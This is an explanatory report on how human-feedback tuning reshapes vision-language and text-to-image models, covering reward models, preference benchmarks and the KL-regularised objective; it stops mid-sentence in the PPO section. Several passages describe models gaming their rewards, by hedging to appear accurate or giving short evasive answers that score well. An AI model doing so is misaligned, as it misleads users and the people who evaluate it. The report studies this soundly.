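# How human feedback changes what vision-language models say and show

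## What is being tuned, and what is "human-recognised knowledge"?

Vision-language models are machine-learning systems that link images and text. Some answer questions about a picture in words, and others produce a picture from a written prompt. Developers first train them on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web. Many developers then adjust the models with human feedback, meaning people's ratings, comparisons or corrections of the outputs. They hope this will bring the outputs closer to what people recognise as correct.

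Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, give an example of what such tuning can change. They showed three versions of LLaVA, an open model, a photograph of a motorcycle with no rider and asked for the gender of the person riding it. The original LLaVA answered that the rider is a woman, and a version with better training examples answered that the rider is a man. The third version, LLaVA-RLHF, which had also gone through feedback tuning, answered that the picture shows only a motorcycle parked at the side of the road.

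The third answer opens with the claim that the image is insufficient to determine the rider's gender, which implies that there is a rider. It then lists the genders the rider might have and ends with a warning against judging gender from visual cues. It never plainly states that the seat is empty. Feedback could have produced this answer by teaching the model to register the empty seat or by teaching it to sound careful, and one example is not enough to tell which.

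### Two kinds of model

An image-to-text model takes an image and a question or instruction and answers in words. Most current designs chain three networks. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the chain in Qwen 2.5 VL, a widely used family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers). A small "merger" network converts those vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. The converted vectors then enter the language model alongside the question, and the model processes them like any other token (a word or piece of a word). LLaVA used the same design in 2023, with a single linear layer as its merger. *Penguin-VL* (2026) also uses these three parts, but its encoder starts as a small text-only language model.

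The encoder is usually first trained with a method called CLIP. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains that CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a picture's vector lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The original version used 400 million captioned images from the web. This training favours keeping information that helps match a picture with its caption, and presumably does less to preserve details such as the exact number of chairs in the background.

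The language model at the end of the chain writes one token at a time. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the standard formula. With $v$ for the image vectors and $w_1$ to $w_n$ for the tokens of a text in their order, it amounts to this:

$$P(w_1, \ldots, w_n \mid v) = P(w_1 \mid v) \cdot P(w_2 \mid v, w_1) \cdots P(w_n \mid v, w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})$$

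The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the image and the tokens before it. No term in the formula represents truth, so a false sentence gets a high probability if its words usually follow one another in such a context.

A text-to-image model runs in the other direction, and the common type is the diffusion model. During training, the developer takes a real picture, mixes in a known amount of random noise, and has a network predict that noise from the spoiled picture and the caption. In the classic version the network's error is

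$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_s, s, c) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $x_s$ the picture at noise level $s$, $c$ the encoded caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes a part, and repeats. The encoded prompt enters at every step and steers what emerges. Many systems do all this on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, works in this way. *Z-Image* (2025) presents a more recent diffusion model with six billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and a variant that needs only a few denoising steps and finishes in under a second.

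### Why errors survive the first training

Pretraining, the long first phase of training on web data, teaches both kinds of model what is likely. A question about "the person riding the motorcycle" presupposes a rider, and in ordinary text the answer names a man or a woman. A model that relies more on the wording than on the picture will answer the same way. When the image does not support what a model says about it, researchers call the statement a hallucination. Earlier work had mostly counted mentions of absent objects, and Sun and colleagues widened the term to include false attributes, relations and surroundings. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) reported that 30 percent of the text from InstructBLIP, then one of the best open models, was hallucinated. Bordes and colleagues also list counting and spatial relations as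 weak points.

Part of the cause may be how the training error is calculated. When only words count towards the error, a model is not penalised for overlooking a visual detail that the words do not depend on. *VIVAS* (2026) attributes a bias towards text to conventional pretraining, and tries to correct it by training the model to predict visual details as well as words.

Text-to-image models fail in a similar way. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people judge pictures from Stable Diffusion before any tuning. The raters accepted about 70 percent of the pictures when the prompt specified a colour, but only 34 percent when it specified a number of objects. A picture of three dogs is as plausible as a picture of two, and is wrong only if the prompt asked for a different number.

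The usual next phase is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. For an image, a question and a reference answer, training raises the probability of each token of the reference answer, which amounts to minimising

$$-\sum_i \log P(a_i \mid v, q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

with $v$ again for the image vectors, $q$ for the question and $a_i$ for the token in position $i$ of the reference answer. This teaches a model to respond to instructions. Sun and colleagues argue that it also teaches guessing, and they trace the argument to a 2023 lecture by the researcher John Schulman. Their illustration is a photograph of a café menu. The person who writes the example answer can read the name, Roly's Café, and writes it down. To the model the same lettering is a blur. Training nevertheless pushes the model to produce "Roly's Café" from that blur, and an admission that the sign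 is illegible would count as an error. Repeated over thousands of examples, the lesson is that a question about unreadable lettering calls for a confident name. The people who write the answers cannot prevent this by being accurate, because they do not know what the model can make out.

Bad training examples add to the problem. Most of LLaVA's training conversations came from a text-only version of GPT-4, which was given captions and object locations but not the pictures, and some of its answers were hallucinated. Sun and colleagues added about 122,000 examples derived from human annotations. Without any feedback tuning, the share of hallucinated answers on their 96-question test fell from 84 to 55 percent for the larger LLaVA model and from 76 to 67 percent for the smaller one. The larger model's drop somewhat overstates the improvement, because they had chosen questions that this model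 failed on.

Imitation also fails to show a model which of its own frequent mistakes to avoid, as Sharma, Levinboim and colleagues pointed out in *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback* (2019). A small trial by Sun and colleagues is consistent with this. They used a model of human judgements to discard between 30 and 70 percent of LLaVA's training data and retrained on the rest, but the hallucination scores hardly changed. They suspect that this was because the training still lacked negative feedback, though they acknowledge that the filter may have been too weak. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts, clearly beats supervised fine-tuning on questions that depend heavily on the image. That result fits the diagnosis but does not isolate guessing as the reason.

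### A short history

Feedback tuning began with text. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere collected people's comparisons of language-model outputs, trained a reward model to predict those judgements, and tuned the language model to score well on it. Work with images also started early, on a small scale, when Sharma and colleagues tuned a captioning model directly on human ratings of captions in 2019. In February 2023, Lee and colleagues extended the approach to text-to-image models, using Stable Diffusion. For image-to-text models built on large language models, Gunjal and colleagues published a feedback-tuned InstructBLIP in August 2023. Sun and colleagues followed in September with LLaVA-RLHF, which they call the first large multimodal model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The claim holds if read narrowly, since the August work tuned its model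 on human labels without reinforcement learning and the 2019 captioner was a much smaller kind of system. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, already grouped several such methods, including RLHF-V, for which people corrected the faulty segments of an answer. Feedback tuning is now a routine part of training. *VIVAS* assigns alignment with human preferences to its last training stage, and *Z-Image* also includes tuning against a reward.

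### What a rater may be rewarding

This report uses "human-recognised knowledge", which is not an established term, to mean what people would accept as correct based on the image, common knowledge or expertise. It excludes taste. The distinction matters because a rating alone doesn't show why a person preferred an answer. They may prefer it because it matches the picture, agrees with what they know about the world, or reads well.

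How much of this a dataset mixes together depends on what the raters were asked. In the data that Sharma and colleagues used, the question was "Is this a good caption for the image?", and a rater could say yes for almost any reason. Lee and colleagues had raters judge only whether a picture matched its prompt, and asked about image quality separately when they later compared models. Sun and colleagues told raters to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only in a tie. But their instructions define a hallucination as an inaccuracy that neither the image nor real-world knowledge supports, which combines errors in seeing with errors in knowledge. They also describe a helpful answer as an engaging one, so taste can decide ties.

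Facts visible in the image are the easiest of these to check. A model that had shifted towards them would make fewer statements that the picture contradicts, even on new pictures that no rater had scored, without losing coverage, which is the share of what is present that a description mentions. The coverage condition is essential because a model can also avoid errors by saying less. Sun and colleagues admit that short or evasive answers can score well on their own test. For a text-to-image model, the equivalent check is counting the tigers when the prompt asks for four.

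A model can seem more accurate when it has only become more cautious. One way to tell the difference would be to ask it the colour of the rider's helmet in two photographs, one showing a motorcycle with a rider in a red helmet and the other a parked motorcycle with no rider. A model whose answers have become more faithful to the picture will say "red" for the first and that there is no rider in the second, while a model that has only learned to sound careful will hedge on both.

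Some questions require shared or expert knowledge because the picture alone does not contain the answer. A second example from Sun and colleagues shows how hard these answers are to judge. The photograph shows an airport with a sign welcoming visitors to Houston, Texas, and the reference answer is only "an airport in Houston". LLaVA-RLHF named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and cited the sign as evidence. Sun and colleagues present this as the more helpful answer, and it may well be right, but Houston has more than one airport and the slogan they quote does not identify which one this is. A real shift towards knowledge would mean more correct answers to such questions when someone checks them against records, or with specialists where the subject demands it, because raters can find a specific name convincing even when it is wrong.

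When two outputs are equally correct, a preference between them reflects taste. If people prefer the tuned model's outputs but its error rate and coverage have not changed, or if they choose the longer or prettier of two equally accurate outputs, the tuning has moved towards what raters like. Some prompts leave little besides taste to reward. For example, "oil painting of sunflowers", one of the test prompts used by Lee and colleagues, specifies only the subject and the medium.

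The boundary is not always clear. When Gunjal and colleagues labelled descriptions piece by piece, they needed a third category besides "accurate" and "inaccurate". They called it "analysis" and used it for interpretation that the image does not directly show, such as a remark on the vibrancy of urban life. They labelled implausible analysis "inaccurate", so the "analysis" category holds both reasonable inference and decoration. When they merged this category with the accurate statements to train a two-way reward model, the model gave analysis very high scores and so favoured descriptions with more commentary and less factual content. They kept analysis as a separate class in the reward model they went on to use.

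## How does a human judgement become a reward?

A reward model cannot reflect a distinction that its training labels leave out, as Gunjal and colleagues found with their "analysis" label. The format of people's judgements therefore limits what a model can learn from them.

### Forms of feedback

The simplest form of feedback is a label of good or bad on a single output, which Lee and colleagues collected for Stable Diffusion. Because each picture is judged on its own, raters can reject every picture for a prompt if all of them are wrong. The label doesn't show where the fault lies, however, and developers who train on a set of good pictures and a set of bad ones have to check for other differences between the sets. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* that if the bad set contains mostly cats, the model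 may wrongly learn to associate cats with bad pictures.

A choice between two outputs for the same prompt largely avoids this, since both pictures ought to show a cat. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, consider comparisons most valuable where absolute correctness is hard to define. That applies more to style than to counting. If a prompt asks for four tigers and the two pictures show three and six, the rater still picks one, although both are wrong. Wu and colleagues make the general point that a choice between two poor pictures gives the model nothing worth copying, while a choice between two excellent ones may carry little information. Allowing ties helps only a little, because a tie can mean that both pictures are good or that both are poor.

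Scoring on several dimensions separates qualities that a single choice combines. MJ-Bench, one of the test sets that *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) surveys, treats the match between picture and prompt separately from image quality, safety and social bias. But raters have to use the scale in the same way, and the scales differ between projects. Nguyen and colleagues found some projects that scored from 1 to 5, others from 1 to 100, and some that only ranked the answers. The work is also slow. In one project they describe, it took 58 annotators and domain experts two months.

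For text, a rater can also correct the faulty phrase, as in RLHF-V. The correction shows where the error is and what should replace it, provided the rater knows the right answer.

Raters can point to the faults in a picture, though they can't retype them as they could in text. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced RichHF-18K, a dataset of this kind of feedback on about 18,000 generated pictures, most of them photorealistic. Raters clicked on points where something was implausible, such as a hand with too many fingers, and separately on points where the picture departed from the prompt. Each click marked a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the picture's height. The raters then clicked on the words of the prompt that the picture had missed or misrepresented, and scored the picture from 1 to 5 on plausibility, match with the prompt,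 aesthetics and overall quality. Liang and colleagues combined the judgements of three raters for each picture by averaging their scores and their maps of clicked discs, and taking the majority's view on each word.

If the prompt asks for a yellow cat and the picture shows a black one, this feedback marks the word "yellow", whereas a plain choice between two pictures would record only that this one lost. Liang and colleagues also found that only about 10 percent of the pictures in Pick-a-Pic, the collection of such choices they drew on, were free of artifacts and implausible details. At that rate, at most about one comparison in five included a clean picture, so people were usually choosing between two flawed ones.

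### From choices to scores

Most reward models nevertheless learn from choices between two outputs, and most of them use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, a paper on text-only reward models, set it out in its usual form:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores the reward model gives to the two outputs, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss for one comparison is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the option people chose. *BaseReward* (2025) applies the same loss to a reward model that takes images as well as text.

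Suppose a reward model scores two descriptions of the parked motorcycle. Description A mentions the empty seat and gets 1.2, and description B mentions a rider and gets 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is 0.69. If they chose A, the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If they chose B, it is $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$, about three times as large.

When A scores 0.8 above B, the loss has a gradient of size 0.31 if a rater chooses A, which widens the gap, and 0.69 if the rater chooses B, which narrows it. These effects balance when 69 percent of raters choose A. The gap therefore estimates how raters would split, and it does not measure how much more accurate A is. If 95 percent of people prefer the prettier of two equally faithful pictures, the gap settles near 2.9. If only 69 percent notice that one of two descriptions miscounts the chairs and choose the other,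 the gap settles at 0.8. A model tuned on these scores would gain more reward from making pictures prettier than from counting correctly.

The formula also determines only the differences between scores for outputs to the same prompt. Adding 10 to both scores does not change the loss, so an output that scores 1.2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an output that scores 0.4 on another.

### Designs of reward models

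For pictures, the easiest starting point is CLIP, which scores a picture by how close its vector is to the prompt's vector. Developers then train CLIP's two encoders further on human choices, so that the chosen picture is closer to the prompt than the rejected one. This is fast, but it represents the whole prompt as one vector. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) note in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* that the untuned CLIP score often misses errors of composition, which would include swapping the colours of a red cube and a blue ball.

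A full vision-language model can process the image, the question and the answer together. Developers turn it into a reward model by adding a small output layer that produces a number instead of the next word. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) presents an open model of this kind with seven billion parameters. The network that Liang and colleagues trained on RichHF-18K has more outputs. It predicts the four scores and two maps of problem areas from the combined image and prompt, and it repeats the prompt with a mark on every word that the image does not match.

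Newer designs, called generative reward models, write out their judgements. *MSRL* (2026) describes how such a model receives both candidate outputs, writes an analysis of each, and then chooses A or B. In *RubricRM* (2026), the model writes criteria for the specific case before it compares the pictures. *Omni-Reward* (2025) lets people state in words what they want judged, so one model could in principle score accuracy in one case and style in another.

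Written reasoning helps more on some tasks than on others. Zhu and colleagues compared immediate verdicts with verdicts given after a written reflection, on three text-only benchmarks. Reflection raised accuracy by 2.3 points on one benchmark and by 9.4 and 6.4 points on the other two, where the comparisons were harder. The probabilities of the two possible verdicts were a good guide to when reflection was worthwhile. In the default setting, the model reflects only if its first verdict is less than about 150 times as probable as the alternative. With images, the model can also misread the picture and then write a long argument for the wrong verdict.

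### PickScore and the Human Preference Scores

*Pick-a-Pic* (2023) introduced a large open collection of choices between pictures and a reward model, PickScore. Users of a web app typed a prompt, received two pictures and chose one, and the app replaced the rejected picture with a new one. Users were judging pictures they had asked for, so they knew what they had in mind, and they could choose for any reason. The first version held more than 500,000 examples and a later one more than a million, with pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and other models of that generation. PickScore is a CLIP model trained further on these choices.

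PickScore gives a picture the same score for every user, so where users differ in taste, it can only average over their preferences. However, the dataset records which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the records of the 631 most active users to fit personal rewards.

Another team also collected a large set of human choices between generated pictures and trained a model, the Human Preference Score (HPS), to predict them. The second version, HPSv2, still builds on CLIP, while HPSv3 builds on a vision-language model from the Qwen family.

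Liang and colleagues compared PickScore with the separate ratings in RichHF-18K, using a correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. PickScore correlated at 0.35 with the match between picture and prompt, at 0.13 with aesthetics, and at 0.01 with plausibility. It followed the prompt more closely than looks, even though the app's users were free to choose the more beautiful picture. An off-the-shelf CLIP model reached only 0.19 on the match with the prompt, so the users' choices probably added information about that match, unless PickScore simply started from a stronger encoder.

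PickScore's near-zero correlation with plausibility ratings is worrying, since anyone can recognise an error like a sixth finger, but it may understate how well PickScore judges plausibility. Liang and colleagues calculated the correlation across many prompts, and training on pairs doesn't determine how PickScore's scores compare from one prompt to another. Their own network, trained on the separate ratings, reached 0.69 on plausibility and only 0.49 on the match with the prompt. This suggests that checking a picture against its prompt is harder to learn, even from direct ratings.

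A stricter test is whether a reward model predicts unseen choices between pictures from newer generators. Hu and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 pairs of pictures from systems such as Imagen 4 and GPT-image-1. They also tested general models they had only prompted to compare the two pictures. Researchers call a model used this way a judge.

| Model | How it was made | Agreement with human choices (%) |
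|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | no training on human choices | 51.0 |
| ImageReward | trained on human choices | 54.0 |
| HPSv2 | trained on human choices | 54.7 |
| PickScore | trained on human choices | 58.6 |
| HPSv3 | trained on human choices | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | prompted as a judge | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | prompted as a judge | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | prompted as a judge | 74.4 |

Random guessing would score 50, so HPSv2 did little better than chance. Hu and colleagues suspect that the older models do poorly because they learned from the flaws of older generators. Scores are also lower because the team removed the easy pairs, on which at least 90 percent of the verdicts from nine model judges agreed. Training on human choices did help. UnifiedReward scored 59.8, while the Qwen model it starts from scored 50.4 when prompted as a judge. Larger general models with no special training as reward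 models did better still. Perhaps a model needs general visual competence to notice much of what people respond to in recent pictures, such as garbled lettering or a missing object.

### What the benchmarks measure

Reward models for image-to-text models go through similar tests. A benchmark consists of pairs of answers, and people have confirmed which answer in each pair is better. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the better answer.

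Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, assembled 1,250 such pairs, 749 of them about hallucination. For the hallucination pairs and the general questions, they kept only pairs that four small models had all misjudged. They then checked the labels by hand and removed pairs in which both answers were correct and differed only in style, so the benchmark tests correctness more than taste. The best judge at the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 67.2 percent overall, and GPT-4o scored 65.8. On pairs drawn at random from the same sources, the Gemini models scored above 95 percent. The low scores therefore come from hard cases, and a reward model that does poorly on them may still be right about most ordinary answers.

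Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. R1-Reward, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason about its judgements, reached 71.9 percent in May 2025, and BaseReward reached about 82 percent in September.

Li and colleagues concluded that judges fail mainly at perception and less at reasoning. GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9 percent of the pairs that depended on whether an object was present, while the average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8 percent. But only the perception pairs had been selected because small models failed on them, which must account for part of the difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher on hallucination (72.5 percent) than on reasoning (64.2 percent). A safer conclusion is that weaker judges often cannot tell whether an object is in the picture, so a reward based on their judgements will fail to penalize some hallucinations.

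*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) separates correctness from preference, which helps in judging whether feedback rewards correctness or taste. Of its 5,211 pairs of answers, 623 match a correct long answer with an incorrect one. In another 654 pairs of long answers, both are correct or both are wrong, so only preference separates them. All eight models tested agreed with people more often on the preference pairs than on the correctness pairs. GPT-4o scored 69.0 percent on preference and 62.6 on correctness, and Llama 3.2 90B scored 68.4 and 60.0. These results suggest that, for long answers, a model acting as judge can predict what people like at least as easily as what is true. Some of the gaps could be due to chance, since each group has only a few hundred pairs, and the eight results are not independent, since every model judged the same pairs.

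Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most accurate judges overall, at 72 percent. The highest score was 87 percent on short questions about a picture, but only 61 percent on recognising hateful memes. In one set of pairs, similar to the question about the motorcycle rider's gender, the judge sees a picture of a person and a question about whether that person is rich or poor, and "unclear" is counted as the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred that answer in 94.5 percent of cases. LLaVA-1.5 preferred it in only 20.1 percent, so a developer who used it as a judge here would usually have rewarded guesses.

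The successor benchmark by Hu and colleagues adds image editing, answers that mix text and pictures, and visual reasoning to the test on generated pictures. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 76.3 percent over the four tasks, ahead of GPT-5 at 72.2 and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, at 64.6. Close calls were the hardest to judge, and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human choice 70.4 percent of the time when both pictures came from the same generator, against 79.7 percent when they came from different ones. This matters for training, which often compares several attempts by one model. In visual reasoning, the judges also favoured answers that contained images, even when the text-only answer was better. Running the same judge nine times and taking the majority verdict raised scores by about one point at most.

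Work from 2026 has focused on harder comparisons and on the accuracy of the labels. *SpatialReward* (2026) introduces a benchmark for edited pictures in which one instruction can combine up to five changes. Experts rate each result on several dimensions, and the ratings are then converted into pairs. *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports a nine-billion-parameter reward model that reasons before scoring. On Hu and colleagues' picture pairs, it beats every open model it was compared with, as well as GPT-4.1, which had scored 65.8 percent in the original test. *RubricRM* found that some pairs in GenAI-Bench, an older, widely used benchmark, contain mismatched images or the wrong winner, which can penalise a reward model for a correct judgement. It therefore also reports results on a verified version.

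These accuracies predict how useful a judge is in practice. Li and colleagues had LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, answer college-level questions eight times each, and had various judges pick the best attempt. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy rose from 35.7 to 52.5 percent, and judges with higher benchmark scores generally produced larger gains. GPT-4o can answer many of these questions itself, so part of the gain probably comes from its own knowledge.

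### Disagreement between raters

Disagreement among raters limits how often a reward model can match them. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A to B, and nothing predicts which one a given person will prefer. The best a model can do is always predict A, which matches a single rater 70 percent of the time. If the benchmark scores the model against the majority of three raters, the ceiling rises to $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3$, or about 78 percent. Two raters picked at random agree only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58$ percent of the time. A reward model can therefore match raters more often than they match one another without detecting anything they missed. The reward model behind LLaVA-RLHF reached 65 percent, against a labeller consistency of 69 percent, so it may have had little left to learn from its data.

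Annotators sometimes disagree because their instructions are unclear. In pilot rounds, Yasunaga and colleagues found that annotators argued over details that were unclear from the picture, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After they told annotators to look only for major errors and omissions, the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61 to 75 percent. The drawback is that annotators then disregard these unclear details, about which an honest answer should admit doubt.

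Other disagreement remains however clear the instructions are. In RichHF-18K, all three raters gave the same score in only about a quarter of cases, though they were within one point of each other in about 85 percent. More raters would make the average more precise, but people with different tastes would still disagree.

Benchmark builders mostly deal with disagreement between annotators by discarding disputed pairs. Li and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.70 between their annotators, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Hu and colleagues dropped ties, pairs with widely scattered ratings and pairs with an average near the middle of the scale, and kept about half of their pairs. Annotators agreed 95.3 percent of the time on the remaining pairs of pictures. Their comparison of the best judges with humans, who score above 90 percent, therefore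 applies to pairs on which the humans already agreed. During tuning, a reward model also has to score disputed outputs.

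## How does the reward change the model?

During tuning, the model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The algorithms differ a good deal, but most optimize the same mathematical objective, which shows what a reward can and cannot do to a model.

### The objective

Let $c$ be the input, which is either an image with a question or a written prompt, and let $y$ be an output. The reference model, meaning the model before feedback tuning, gives $y$ the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)$, and the tuned model gives it $\pi(y \mid c)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the usual objective as

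$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(c, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)}\right]$$

The first term is the average reward of the tuned model's outputs, and the second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to outputs, and it grows as the tuned model gives more probability to outputs that the reference model rarely produces. The developer chooses $\beta$, which sets how much reward is needed to offset a given divergence.

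There are two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it learned from, so a tuned model whose outputs are very different may get higher scores than it should. Second, the penalty preserves variety, which would be a problem even with a flawless reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that a model that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. A text-to-image model trained this way would draw the same sunflower every time it was asked for one.

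### The solution

For a fixed input, both terms are averages over the tuned model's outputs, so they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(c,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)}\right] = -\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)\, e^{r(c,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right would be a set of probabilities if it added up to 1 over all outputs. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(c) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)\, e^{r(c,y)/\beta}$, gives

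$$\pi^*(y \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)\, e^{r(c,y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes $-\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(c)$. The last term does not depend on the tuned model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible tuned model is $\pi^*$ itself. Each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$.

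Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for AI agents, which carry out sequences of actions. Scores from reward models trained on pairs are not comparable across prompts, but this does not affect the solution, because a constant added to every score for one input cancels out of the fraction.

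### The motorcycle question again

Suppose the reference model, asked for the gender of the person on the parked motorcycle, answers "a woman" with probability 0.60, "a man" with probability 0.30 and "no one" with probability 0.10. These numbers are invented. The reward is 2 for "no one" and 0 for the other two. At $\beta = 1$, the weight of "no one" becomes $0.10 \times e^2 = 0.74$, while the other weights stay at 0.60 and 0.30. The weights sum to 1.64, so the new probability of "no one" is $0.74 / 1.64 = 0.45$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier is $e^4$, about 55, and the probability rises to 0.86.

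| Answer | Before tuning | Reward for "no one", β = 1 | Reward for "no one", β = 0.5 | Reward for "a woman", β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a woman" | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| "a man" | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| "no one" | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

The best model at $\beta = 1$ is still wrong more often than right. A model that always answered "no one" would earn the full reward of 2, but its penalty would be $\log(1/0.10) = 2.30$, for a total of −0.30. The unchanged model scores 0.20, and the solution in the table scores 0.49.

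In the last column, the reward model mistakenly gives the 2 to "a woman". The odds of the rewarded answer rise by the same factor as before, about 7.4, because the derivation doesn't depend on which answer is true. But the model already tended to give this wrong answer, so the mistaken reward raises its probability to 0.92, while a correct reward of equal size raised the right answer's only to 0.45. Raters' mistakes are therefore most harmful where the model already makes the same ones.

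The size of $\beta$ also determines how a split among raters affects the model's outputs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.8 means that about 69 percent of raters prefer one output to the other. If the reference model produced the two equally often, a model tuned at $\beta = 1$ would produce them in the proportion 69 to 31. Rafailov and colleagues mostly used $\beta = 0.1, at which the same gap multiplies the odds by $e^8$, or nearly 3,000. The model then produces the preferred output almost every time, even though about three in ten raters preferred the other. This is helpful if the majority chose that output because the other miscounted the chairs in an image, but much less so if they chose it for its warmer tone.

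### What the formula implies

An output with zero probability before tuning still has zero probability afterwards, whatever its reward. In practice, a network gives nearly every output some probability, but a tiny one takes a very large reward to become likely. If "no one" had started at one in a million, a reward of 2 at $\beta = 0.5$ would have raised it to about 55 in a million, and it would take a reward of about 7 to reach one half. So for any given input, the exact solution reweights answers that the model could already produce. If the model can't read the blurred lettering on the café menu, rewarding the correct name makes that name more probable for that photograph without making the lettering legible to the model.

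Diversity tends to fall as $\beta$ falls, because the multiplier grows and the highest-scoring outputs gain probability, but it can rise first. In the example, the chance that two randomly drawn answers agree drops from 0.46 before tuning to 0.37 at $\beta = 1$, because the reward favours a rare answer and evens out the distribution. It then climbs to 0.75 at $\beta = 0.5$ and approaches 1 as $\beta$ falls further. Outputs with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies, so "a woman" and "a man" stay at two to one in every column where neither is rewarded. In theory, a reward that measured only accuracy would therefore preserve the variety among equally accurate outputs.

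### Where training departs from it

The derivation treats each input separately, as if a developer could set the probabilities for one photograph without affecting any other. But a network uses the same parameters for every input, and Korbak and colleagues note that there may be no setting of those parameters that expresses the exact solution. A model can therefore approximate a good target badly. This is a different failure from what they call misspecifying the target, as with the reward for "a woman", but a developer who sees only the tuned model's mistakes can easily confuse the two.

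Because the model uses the same parameters for every picture, raising the probability of the answer "no one" for one parked motorcycle also changes its answers for other pictures. The reward on the first picture does not determine how they change. The model may come to rely on whether the seat is empty, which would help on photographs that no reward model has scored. It may also start to answer "no one" when a rider is plainly there. Both changes could earn the same reward during training, so only tests on new pictures can distinguish them.

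Training also usually stops before it reaches the solution. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 report on risks from language models, reviews evidence that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. With the penalty, a model got a higher reward-model score for the same distance, but did no better on what the reward was supposed to measure. The $\beta$ that a developer reports is therefore one of several limits on how far the model moves, along with the number of training steps and the size of each step.

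### Tuning text by trial: PPO

An image-to-text model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A gradient cannot pass through a random pick, so reinforcement learning uses trial and error. Nguyen and colleagues describe each token as an action the model takes in response to the image, the question and the tokens written so far. After the model writes an answer, the algorithm raises the probabilities of its tokens if the answer scored better than expected and lowers them if it scored worse.

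For years, the standard algorithm for training language models on a reward was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general method introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The current model answers a batch of questions. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the developer subtracts the KL penalty from the score, usually token by token, as Sun and colleagues describe for LLaVA-RLHF. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected reward at each point in the answer. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of a token is roughly how much better the result was than this estimate.

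PPO then adjusts the model to increase

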